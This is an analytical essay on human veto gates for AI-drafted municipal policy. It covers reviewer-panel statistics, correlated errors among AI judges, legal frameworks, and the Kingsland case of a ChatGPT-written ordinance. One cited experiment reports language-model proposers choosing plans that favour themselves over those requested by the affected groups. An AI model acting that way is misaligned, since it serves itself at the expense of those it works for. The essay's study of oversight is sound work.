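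Requiring two of three reviewers to agree on a veto leads to fewer missed violations and fewer wrongful vetoes than relying on a single reviewer. Letting any one of the three veto catches 2.25 more violations than requiring two, but adds about 52 wrongful vetoes, so it is worth it only if a missed violation does more harm than about 23 wrongful vetoes. A missed violation that affects a household's drinking water may well do that much harm. Requiring all three to agree makes sense only if one wrongful veto is worse than about two and a half missed violations, which is hard to imagine for a red line.

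Sah and Stiglitz also prove that an organisation should require more approvals when the projects it receives are worse. If a new model drafted more violations, the city should therefore make refusal easier. However, the number of refusals required should usually rise with the size of the panel. If any one of nine reviewers could refuse a proposal, the city would get about 142 wrongful vetoes a year.

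All of this takes each reviewer's error rates as fixed. In practice, a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will read the same draft may read it less carefully.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The table's bigger weakness is the assumption that reviewers catch violations independently. Suppose all three read the same AI-written summary, and it leaves out the offending clause in a fifth of the violations. None of them can catch those 3.2 violations. To keep each reviewer's overall catch rate at 75%, suppose also that each catches 93.75% of the other 12.8.

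If any one of the three reviewers can veto a proposal, they now catch 12.8 violations a year, compared with 12 for a single reviewer, so paying two more reviewers catches less than one extra violation a year. If two must agree to a veto, they catch 12.7, and if all three must agree, they catch 10.5. Provided wrongful vetoes are still independent, letting any one reviewer veto adds about 52 wrongful vetoes compared with requiring two to agree, as before, but now catches only 0.14 more violations. A missed violation would have to be about 370 times as bad as a wrongful veto to justify that.

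*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between any two members' votes. In the example with the summary, γ is 0.75 for violations, so the three reviewers are worth 1.2 independent ones. Hiring more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/γ. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth only about ten.

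Unanimity can mislead for the same reason. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about five times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 in their underlying judgements, they were all wrong together in about 1.5% of cases.

Most measurements of how closely reviewers' judgements correlate come from AI reviewers, which a city might want to use as extra readers. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking code or verifying a claim against evidence. Openly downloadable models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in their underlying judgements.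 When the same model judged the same item repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking it three times is nearly the same as asking it once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single AI judge did better than a panel of nine.

These figures don't measure how correlated human reviewers are. Reviewers who share an office, a training course and a summary could easily be as correlated, but that would need checking.

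Li and Hai also tested ways to choose the number of votes required. Simple majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on how serious each kind of error is, while assuming that errors are independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlation between errors cut it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the seriousness of errors, which a council can discuss before it has any data on its reviewers.

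The city can also reduce the correlation itself. Suppose one of the three reviewers reads the full draft and catches 75% of violations, whether or not the summary mentions them. The three together then catch about 15.2 violations if any one of them can refuse the draft. If two must agree to refuse, they catch only 12.4, because the other two, who read only the summary, can't second an objection to a clause it omits. The simplest remedy is for everyone to read the full draft. Failing that, a reviewer who finds a violation should show it to the others before they vote.

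### Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

Majority voting among residents raises a different problem, because a proposal can suit most people and be terrible for the rest. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group the power to veto a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, state the rule as

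v = ⌈m × s / n⌉ − 1

where m is the number of options, s is the size of the group, n is the number of voters, and the brackets mean rounding up. The subtraction ensures that at least one option always survives.

Suppose the AI drafts three plans, A, B and C, for paying for new water pipes, and 100 residents rank them. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A (the rankings are an example from Ianovski and Kondratev). A wins under majority voting, although 40 residents rank it last. Under Moulin's rule, the 40 can veto ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 plan, and they strike out A. The 60 can veto ⌈1.8⌉ − 1 = 1 plan, and they strike out C. That leaves B, which nobody ranks last.

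Moulin also showed that groups can't safely have more power than this. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger share would sometimes leave no options. The paper adds two conditions that would suit a public gate. Nobody may help block an option they find acceptable, and it must be possible to name the group responsible for every blocked option.

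Whoever writes the list of options can manipulate the rule. If the AI drafts plan A in three slightly different versions, there are five options. The 40 can still veto only one, while the 60 can now veto both B and C, so some version of A wins. An AI can produce such variants in seconds. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which applies Moulin's idea to AI-written statements, therefore stresses that the source of the options has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

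The rule also gives a minority no veto when there is only one proposal. With two options, the proposal and the fallback policy, a group of 40 gets ⌈0.8⌉ − 1 = 0 vetoes, and only a group of more than half gets one. The city could apply the formula to the whole year, which would give a group with 10% of the residents 39 refusals among the 400 drafts. But the group could use these on anything it disliked, so this would be a rationed open veto. A red-line veto shouldn't be rationed, because a neighbourhood that had used up its refusals could lose its water. Proportional vetoes are more useful for choosing between several drafts that have all passed the gate.

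### Hold-up and capture

A veto is valuable to others, so its holder can sell it. In a *hold-up*, a veto holder threatens to refuse an acceptable proposal unless she gets a favour, such as a new bus stop on her street. In *capture*, the veto holder serves an interested party, which may want a violation passed or a harmless proposal stopped.

Affected groups have their own interests, and the usual fear is that they will block everything. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested this on a small scale, with language models representing three groups. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each run under two conditions, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at some group's expense. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the groups, but they missed many deals that would have helped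 them all.

In all 60 games of a second experiment, the representative facing a loss asked for a plan that would leave everyone better off. But only the proposer could put a plan to the vote, and it often chose one that gave itself more points. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second group vetoed.

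Each game had two versions. When the proposer saw only a reminder that it needed three votes, 6 of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the threatened group vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed it, and all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed.

The players were models instructed to maximise known payoffs, so the games left out grudges and any incentive to bluff. The results still suggest a simple remedy for a city that gives affected residents a veto: letting them put an alternative on the council's agenda when they refuse a plan. According to Ali's figures, a vote on the requested plan would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games, though Ali did not run that version.

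When officials or panels hold the veto, the red lines themselves protect against hold-up, because a reviewer who wants a favour can't refuse an acceptable proposal without naming a line it supposedly crosses.

If any one of three reviewers can veto a proposal, a single reviewer who refuses everything blocks all 384 acceptable proposals. If two must agree to refuse, the panel blocks about 37 of them, because at least one of the two honest reviewers must also refuse the same proposal by mistake. But requiring two refusals makes the panel more vulnerable to a reviewer bribed to approve everything. The other two must then both refuse a violation to block it, so the panel catches 9 violations instead of 13.5. If one refusal is enough, the same bribe only reduces the number caught from 15.75 to 15.

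The other weak point is how reviewers are appointed. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their AI systems. Landemore and Tang (2026) reply in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply. They favour a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments. The city has the same problem if the finance office picks the reviewers or renews their contracts.

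The council can appoint reviewers itself for a single fixed term, so they aren't trying to win reappointment, and stagger the terms so the panel always has experienced members. It can also draw three reviewers by lot from a larger pool after each draft is final, which leaves the proposer little time to lobby them. A reviewer with a personal stake in a draft should step aside for another from the pool. Asking an affected group to step aside would defeat the purpose of giving it a veto, so the council can instead limit the group's veto to the red lines that protect it.

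## Making a refusal binding

A well-chosen reviewer achieves little if the finance office can carry on after she refuses. A refusal binds only if five conditions hold:

1. A proposal has no effect before the commit.
2. Nobody can commit a proposal without taking it through the gate.
3. The veto holder can refuse without anyone else's consent.
4. If anyone can overrule a refusal, the rules name that person or body, and every use of the power goes on the record.
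5. Nobody can punish the veto holder for refusing.

The first condition covers more than enforcement. While the shut-off rule waits for review, the water utility might order remote-controlled valves and send late payers a warning. A refusal would then waste the money spent on the valves, and some families would already have borrowed to pay their bills. The city therefore has to forbid spending and public notices based on a draft.

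The utility's manager could get around the gate by putting the shut-off rule in a staff instruction, a contract with a billing company or a "pilot scheme". The gate's rules should therefore define a policy by its effect on residents, whatever the document is called. The city can also refuse to publish any policy without a clearance number from the reviewer, and its ordinance can make an uncleared policy void. Requiring a clearance number prevents honest mistakes with little effort. Voiding the policy also works against a determined manager, but only after a resident sues.

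If only AI-drafted proposals need clearance, the easiest way for a department to avoid the gate is to present the model's text as its own. The council can require a signed declaration about AI use with each proposal, or send every proposal through the gate. The second option closes the loophole but means the reviewer must also check human-written proposals.

The third condition fails if a refusal needs a countersignature. If an equally accurate city attorney must approve each refusal, the gate catches only 9 of the 16 violations, the same number as with two reviewers when approval from either is enough. A panel in which two of three members must agree still meets this condition, because the panel itself holds the veto.

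A red line does not bind if a refusal can be overruled because of the proposal's benefits. An appeal body that considers only whether the draft crosses the line can correct mistakes without weakening it. Suppose the body reverses 90% of wrongful vetoes and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones. Out of the reviewer's 31 refusals a year, it would release about 17 acceptable proposals and one violation.

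It can be hard to prove that a reviewer was punished for refusing a proposal. A manager can dismiss her, but can also cut her staff or set her a target for approvals. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece about companies, argues that the person whose job is to override an AI system bears the consequences of doing so. A fixed term protects the reviewer's job, and a separate budget protects her staff. She also needs protection from being sued personally over refusals made in good faith.

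The council created the gate, so it can still repeal it. A delay helps here, as it does with changes to the red lines. The council could require a public vote to suspend the gate, held some weeks before any vote on the refused proposal.

### What happens when nobody acts

A deadline for reviewing a proposal needs a rule for whether the proposal passes or fails if the reviewer doesn't respond. The US Constitution uses both rules. If the President neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevented its return, in which case it fails. The UK Parliament also uses both for regulations that ministers make. Under the negative procedure, a regulation stands unless either House votes against it, usually within 40 days, while the affirmative procedure requires a vote in favour.

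Suppose the city's reviewer doesn't get to 40 of the 400 proposals before the deadline. At the usual rate, those 40 would contain an average of 1.6 violations.

| | She reviews all 400 | 40 unread, silence passes them | 40 unread, silence fails them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that get through | 4 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Acceptable proposals stopped | about 19 | about 17 | about 56 |

Failing the unread drafts instead of passing them stops 1.6 more violations and about 38 more acceptable proposals. It is the better rule if letting one violation through does more harm than delaying 24 acceptable proposals. That condition is fairly easy to meet for a red line, because a department can resubmit a proposal that ran out of time, whereas a family without water is harmed immediately.

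Silence should therefore normally mean that the proposal fails. It can mean approval when the fallback policy is dangerous and the city can easily reverse the new one. For example, if the city's rules for warning residents about contaminated water are about to expire, a delay could leave the city without any.

Each silence rule also gives somebody a reason to misuse it. If silence means approval, a department gains by submitting drafts just before the reviewer's holiday. If silence means failure, the reviewer has an open veto, because she can kill a proposal by ignoring it and never name a red line. The city can prevent this by sending an unread draft to a substitute reviewer with a second, shorter deadline. If the substitute misses that deadline too, the draft fails, and the record should show that it lapsed rather than being refused.

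### Emergency procedures

Some proposals can't wait for either deadline. If a main pipe bursts on a Saturday, the city may need rules for rationing water that evening. But an emergency route is also quicker for ordinary business, so departments have a reason to call it urgent. Once a few have done so without trouble, the others look slow. Temporary measures then get renewed because ending them takes more work than extending them.

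US agencies can skip the public comment stage if they have "good cause" to find it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies had published no proposed rule for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Agencies most often cited good cause as the justification. They also use the exception for minor corrections and for tight deadlines set by Congress, so many of these rules weren't emergencies in the ordinary sense.

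If 35% of the city's proposals skipped the gate, 5.6 violations a year would go through without review. The reviewer would miss another 2.6 among the rest. The total of 8.2 would be about twice the present 4, even though the reviewer would be as accurate as before.

An emergency route is less likely to be overused if measures that take it must still pass the veto gate. The city could let the mayor put a measure into effect for 14 days, with full review starting at once and no renewal unless the reviewer clears it. The department that wants the measure should not declare the emergency. Measures the city can't undo within the 14 days should not use the emergency route; a reviewer on call can instead check them against the red lines within hours. The council should publish the number of emergency measures each year, because a rising share is the first sign that departments are using the route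 for ordinary business.

### A proposed veto over military uses of AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a binding "institutional veto power" for a different purpose, to keep AI research out of weapons and surveillance systems. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of research but could not stop anyone from doing or publishing it. The veto would not need a new treaty, because universities could write it into licences and funders could make it a condition of grants.

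The red-line veto would apply only to risks defined beforehand, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics statements fail without such a power for three reasons. Responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame the others. Institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't. And a documented ethics review can substitute for changing the decision.

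They illustrate the argument with a small model. If n people or organisations share responsibility, the fraction of it that anyone can enforce is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

where α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest. With the default values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, this gives about 13%. The default values also imply that competing institutions settle at a restraint level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the two figures, so even a complete ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm. With a veto, ρ is 1 by definition and restraint is whatever level the user enters. The model therefore can't show that a veto works, because it assumes that the veto is obeyed.

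The sample charter for a university committee is more useful for designing a gate. The committee has eight members (three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer), and five must vote for a veto. It has 30 days to decide and publishes its reasons, but the charter has no rule for what happens if the committee misses this deadline. A case also reaches the committee only if a member, a faculty member or an outside community representative raises it, so a transfer that nobody notices goes ahead. Although Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to hold the veto directly, the charter gives their representatives only two of the five votes needed for a veto.

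Appeals against a refusal can be allowed on several grounds, including factual error and proportionality. A city should leave out proportionality, because it would let a department argue that a proposal's benefits justify exceeding the limit the veto enforces.

### Lessons from nuclear controls, ethics boards and export controls

Sahoo and colleagues draw their design from three older systems. They conclude that a veto works at a specific decision point, has to be binding, and needs automatic material consequences when someone ignores it.

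Nuclear controls are the weakest match for policy drafting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and tracks materials, but it can't stop a government from building a bomb. It reports violations to the UN Security Council. Sahoo and colleagues describe the resulting sanctions as automatic, but the Council has to vote on them and any of its five permanent members can block them. They acknowledge elsewhere that powerful states can shield themselves and their allies, and that North Korea left the treaty in 2003, much as a city council could repeal its gate. The useful lesson for a city comes from inspection. The IAEA found Iraq's secret programme partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and a clerk who sees a department going around the gate likewise needs a safe way to report it.

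The ethics boards that review medical research are the closest match. They examine a study before it starts, and researchers covered by the US rules can't begin without approval, so a study can't go ahead if the board doesn't respond. A university's officials can reject a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. A city could copy this rule, since the council would still be free to vote down a proposal that the reviewer had cleared.

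The boards' grounds for refusal are less suitable. A board weighs a study's risks against its benefits, while a red line rules out such weighing. The boards also look mainly at harm to participants, and under US rules they are not supposed to count a study's possible long-term effects on public policy. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with making abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study rare, but acknowledge that quality varies and that an institution's culture can undermine a board's authority.

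Export controls resemble red lines in that the government publishes a list of restricted technologies and exporters need a licence to ship anything on it. Sahoo and colleagues put the penalties at up to $300,000 per violation in civil cases and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. This suggests punishing officials who bypass the gate as well as voiding the policy. But exporters decide for themselves whether a product is on the list, and a city that let departments decide which of their drafts needed review would be trusting them to spot their own violations.

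Another difference is that the three systems mostly let a government or an international body restrain somebody else, whereas a city council that sets up a gate restrains itself. The examples are therefore better evidence for early review and written limits than for the claim that a council will obey its own reviewer.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act does not require a veto over AI-drafted policy.

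Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists eight areas, including policing, hiring and border control, but not drafting laws or general policy. The closest entry covers courts and elections. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples, such as software that drafts court judgments, which is high-risk because it applies law to the facts of a case. None of them involves drafting a regulation.

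If the hypothetical city were in the EU, an AI that drafted its shut-off rule would therefore fall outside Article 14. An AI that decided which households should lose an essential public service could well be covered, because the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reduce or withdraw such services. Hiring a reviewer wouldn't change either result, since under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

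Article 14 contains one real gate. When an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can block the action by withholding confirmation, including by not responding. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers two checks disproportionate.

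These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

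### What UK law requires

Britain's data protection law, the UK GDPR (formally still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), covers decisions about individuals. The UK Parliament has since rewritten the part on automated decisions as Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

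They work as follows:

- Article 22A defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person whose data is involved. A decision is "solely automated" if it has no meaningful human involvement.
- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C gives people affected by a solely automated decision the right to learn about it, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene.
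- Article 22D lets a minister define meaningful human involvement by regulation, subject to a vote in Parliament under the affirmative procedure.

A general shut-off rule doesn't single anyone out, so drafting it with AI doesn't trigger these rights. A later decision to cut off a particular family could trigger them if software made it alone. Even then, a human gets involved only after the decision, so these rights resemble an appeal more than a veto.

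Human review also changes which rules apply. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated. If an official is meaningfully involved, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, which gives an authority a reason to exaggerate how much its staff do. A city could borrow a demanding definition from the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), which considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and not if it is a formality.

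*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, goes further and recommends an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The committee wants reviewers to have the information and independence to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission and enough time to act on it. This is good advice for a veto gate, but the committee was discussing automated decisions that affect particular people, and its recommendations to the government are not law.

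English law has an older duty that does apply to general policy. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in the Tameside case that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. A newly elected council in Tameside had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation, but had not found out whether it could. The dispute was about schooling for a whole area, so the duty is not limited to decisions about one person.

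Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on an AI should have to inquire into whether it is suitable and reliable. He bases this on cases that did not involve AI. In one, about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether such a lenient test is enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about an AI's reliability matters more to a rational decision the more an official relies on the AI.

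If Huq is right, an English council that adopted the shut-off rule after reading only the AI's summary could lose in court. But the duty falls on the council as decision-maker and gives a reviewer no power to refuse. English law may limit such a power, since a public authority generally can't give up its discretion in advance. The council would be safer giving the reviewer a veto over what reaches its agenda, with a public procedure for exceptions, than promising to obey her in every case.

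### US law on reasons and disclosure

US federal law regulates general policy more directly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to consider public comments and publish a statement of a rule's basis and purpose. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The case concerned the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, so the duty also covers deregulation. The Act applies to federal agencies, so a city has to look to state law.

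The duty concerns the reasons for a rule, whoever drafts it, so an agency can ask a model for a persuasive explanation after making its choice. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation was contrived, but the challengers in that case had evidence about how the decision was really made.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people challenging AI-written rules will usually lack such evidence (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). To challenge a rule for improper use of AI, someone has to know that the agency used it, but agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings, and AI-written text can pass undetected. Courts also assume that officials did their work properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise,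 a principle called the "presumption of regularity". Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with a rule but thinks that people should make the policy decisions.

An agency could answer that it has never told the public which employee or contractor wrote which paragraph, and that a court can judge the published reasons on their merits. Dooling replies that this secrecy may have been acceptable when everyone could assume the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI has destroyed it.

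The case for disclosure is stronger for a veto gate than for judicial review. A court may find a rule well reasoned without knowing who wrote it, but a gate that covers only AI-drafted proposals can't work unless somebody discloses the AI's role. A false declaration should therefore void the clearance, so that a department gains nothing by hiding its use of AI.

### Who can hold a binding veto in the United States

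The Constitution also limits who can refuse. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his US visa. The immigration service suspended his deportation, but a statute let either house of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House of Representatives cancelled his in 1975.

The Supreme Court struck down this power by seven to two. It reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which is a legislative act. The Constitution requires both houses to pass such an act and present it to the President. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with similar vetoes, many over agency rules. He thought Congress needed these vetoes to control the powers it had given agencies.

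Congress can't give one house or one of its committees a binding veto over AI-drafted federal rules. Since 1996 it has had a special procedure for canceling new rules, but both houses must vote for the cancellation and the President must sign it, unless Congress overrides his veto. Giving a binding veto to a citizens' assembly would face another obstacle, because the Constitution requires anyone with significant, continuing federal authority to be appointed as an officer of the United States.

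A veto within the executive branch is easier to create. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate an immigration board's decisions as long as his own regulations left them to the board's independent judgement. An agency could give an official a veto by regulation, and would generally have to respect that veto until it repealed the regulation.

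Congress could also regain most of its old power by passing a statute that gives an agency's rule no effect until both houses and the President approve it. Either house could then stop a rule by doing nothing. The REINS Act, a bill introduced repeatedly in Congress, proposes this for major rules.

*Chadha* does not bind states or cities, which have their own constitutions and charters. Since 1992, New Jersey's constitution has allowed its legislature to invalidate state regulations, but only if they conflict with the intent of the law they implement. Both houses must agree, but the governor does not have to sign. The hypothetical city would need a lawyer to check whether its charter lets the council give an outside panel a binding veto.

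The ruling also weakened a safeguard against permanent emergencies. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a national emergency without the President's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law so that the President could veto such a resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

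## Reviewing a proposal without rubber-stamping it

In March 2026 the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, voted 3–0 for data centre rules that ChatGPT had mostly written, and later repealed them. The case is unusually well documented because the city manager, Lee Spell, gave the reporter Steven Hsieh his ChatGPT history, which covered 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh had asked more than 120 local governments for such records, and the few others that responded with records sent screenshots of a handful of chats. Hsieh reported his findings in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

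### How Kingsland adopted an AI-written ordinance

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer. Late in 2025 he heard that a data centre might come to the city, which had no rules for one. On 23 December he took regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute.

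Spell submitted the ordinance and the council adopted it on 9 March. Just before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), nobody told the council before its votes that an AI had written the texts, and the city has no documented policy on AI use.

Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) lists several problems that came out afterwards. The ordinance confined large data centres to light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of drawing more. The council had held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before a zoning decision, although Spell maintains that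 this decision may not have needed one.

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with an environmental group, and later that day he asked ChatGPT to reword an email so it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law. The city then proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The businessman withdrew his application on 4 May. *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (The Current, 2026) notes that the commander of a nearby naval submarine base had asked the city a few days earlier to postpone it. The council eventually rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city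 manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that DeKalb County's commissioners unanimously rejected their proposed rules in June, after about a year of discussion. If Spell had copied these rules, as seems likely, Kingsland enacted a text that DeKalb was still debating.

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Some sessions lasted three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. An anti-discrimination policy passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. The logs don't record what anybody read outside ChatGPT, so Spell may be right that somebody reviewed every text. But whoever reviewed the data centre ordinance either didn't compare its zones with those in the city's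 code or didn't act on the difference.

According to Raw Story, a second ordinance, on preventing dirty water from flowing back into the mains, came about in much the same way. ChatGPT offered to expand a draft, add a fee schedule and write a guide for staff, and Spell accepted every offer. The city adopted the result within two weeks with hardly any changes. The ordinance set a $25 annual fee, but the city's water superintendent later told Hsieh that people should pay it only once.

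A gate could have caught each problem before the vote, but at different points:

| Problem | What would have caught it |
|---|---|
| The council didn't know that an AI wrote the draft | A signed declaration of AI use on submission |
| The code has no heavy industrial zone | A comparison of the draft's terms with the city code |
| The city manager can waive the cooling requirement | A reviewer's own reading of the full text |
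| No public hearing | Proof of the hearing before the reviewer clears the draft |
| An annual fee that should be a one-time charge | A question to the water superintendent |

Most of these are ordinary defects, such as naming a zone that doesn't exist, and a reviewer with only a red-line veto couldn't refuse a draft for them. The clerk who receives drafts should therefore be able to return defective ones for correction, which is a smaller power than a veto. The missing hearing is different, because a council could easily adopt a red line barring a vote on any proposal until the legally required hearings have been held. The cooling waiver may have been deliberate, but it also gave a power to the official who commissioned the draft, and the council should at least have known that.

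Councils can make such mistakes without AI. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025) describes a Georgia county that repealed its data centre rules seven weeks after passing them because it doubted it had passed them legally. AI probably makes such mistakes more common by removing the weeks of drafting in which a lawyer or planner might have noticed them.

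### Why reviewers approve what they should refuse

Kingsland's council received a fluent draft from its own city manager and had no obvious reason to distrust it. Even reviewers who know that a machine produced a recommendation can follow it too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

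When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is good evidence that expertise gives only partial protection. The percentages don't predict what happens in a hospital, because the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust.

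In the hypothetical city, the software that flags possible violations could have the same effect. Suppose it flags 12 of the 16 violations. The reviewer reads flagged drafts closely and refuses 11 of those 12, but she reads unflagged drafts less carefully and catches only one of the other four. She still stops 12 of the 16 violations, but she adds almost nothing to the software because it had already flagged 11 of them.

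The way a proposer presents a draft can mislead the reviewer even if every statement in the summary is true. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else, apparently without realising it. If the finance office's summary of the shut-off rule covers only unpaid bills, the reviewer may think about revenue and overlook what happens in a home without water.

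Lack of time makes it harder to examine a proposal closely. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors signed every rejection without having time to read the file.

Disagreeing with a machine also tends to take more work than agreeing with it. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. HUD's instructions for SweetREX were similarly lopsided in favour of deletion. An official with a long queue of cases may follow such a tool without trusting it, because agreeing is quicker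 and nobody will ask her why she agreed.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

One of Green's two criticisms is that people can't do what these policies ask. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion doesn't help much if officials use it badly. Policies that call for meaningful involvement need an overseer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the other evidence. But he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after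 training and explicit instructions to check.

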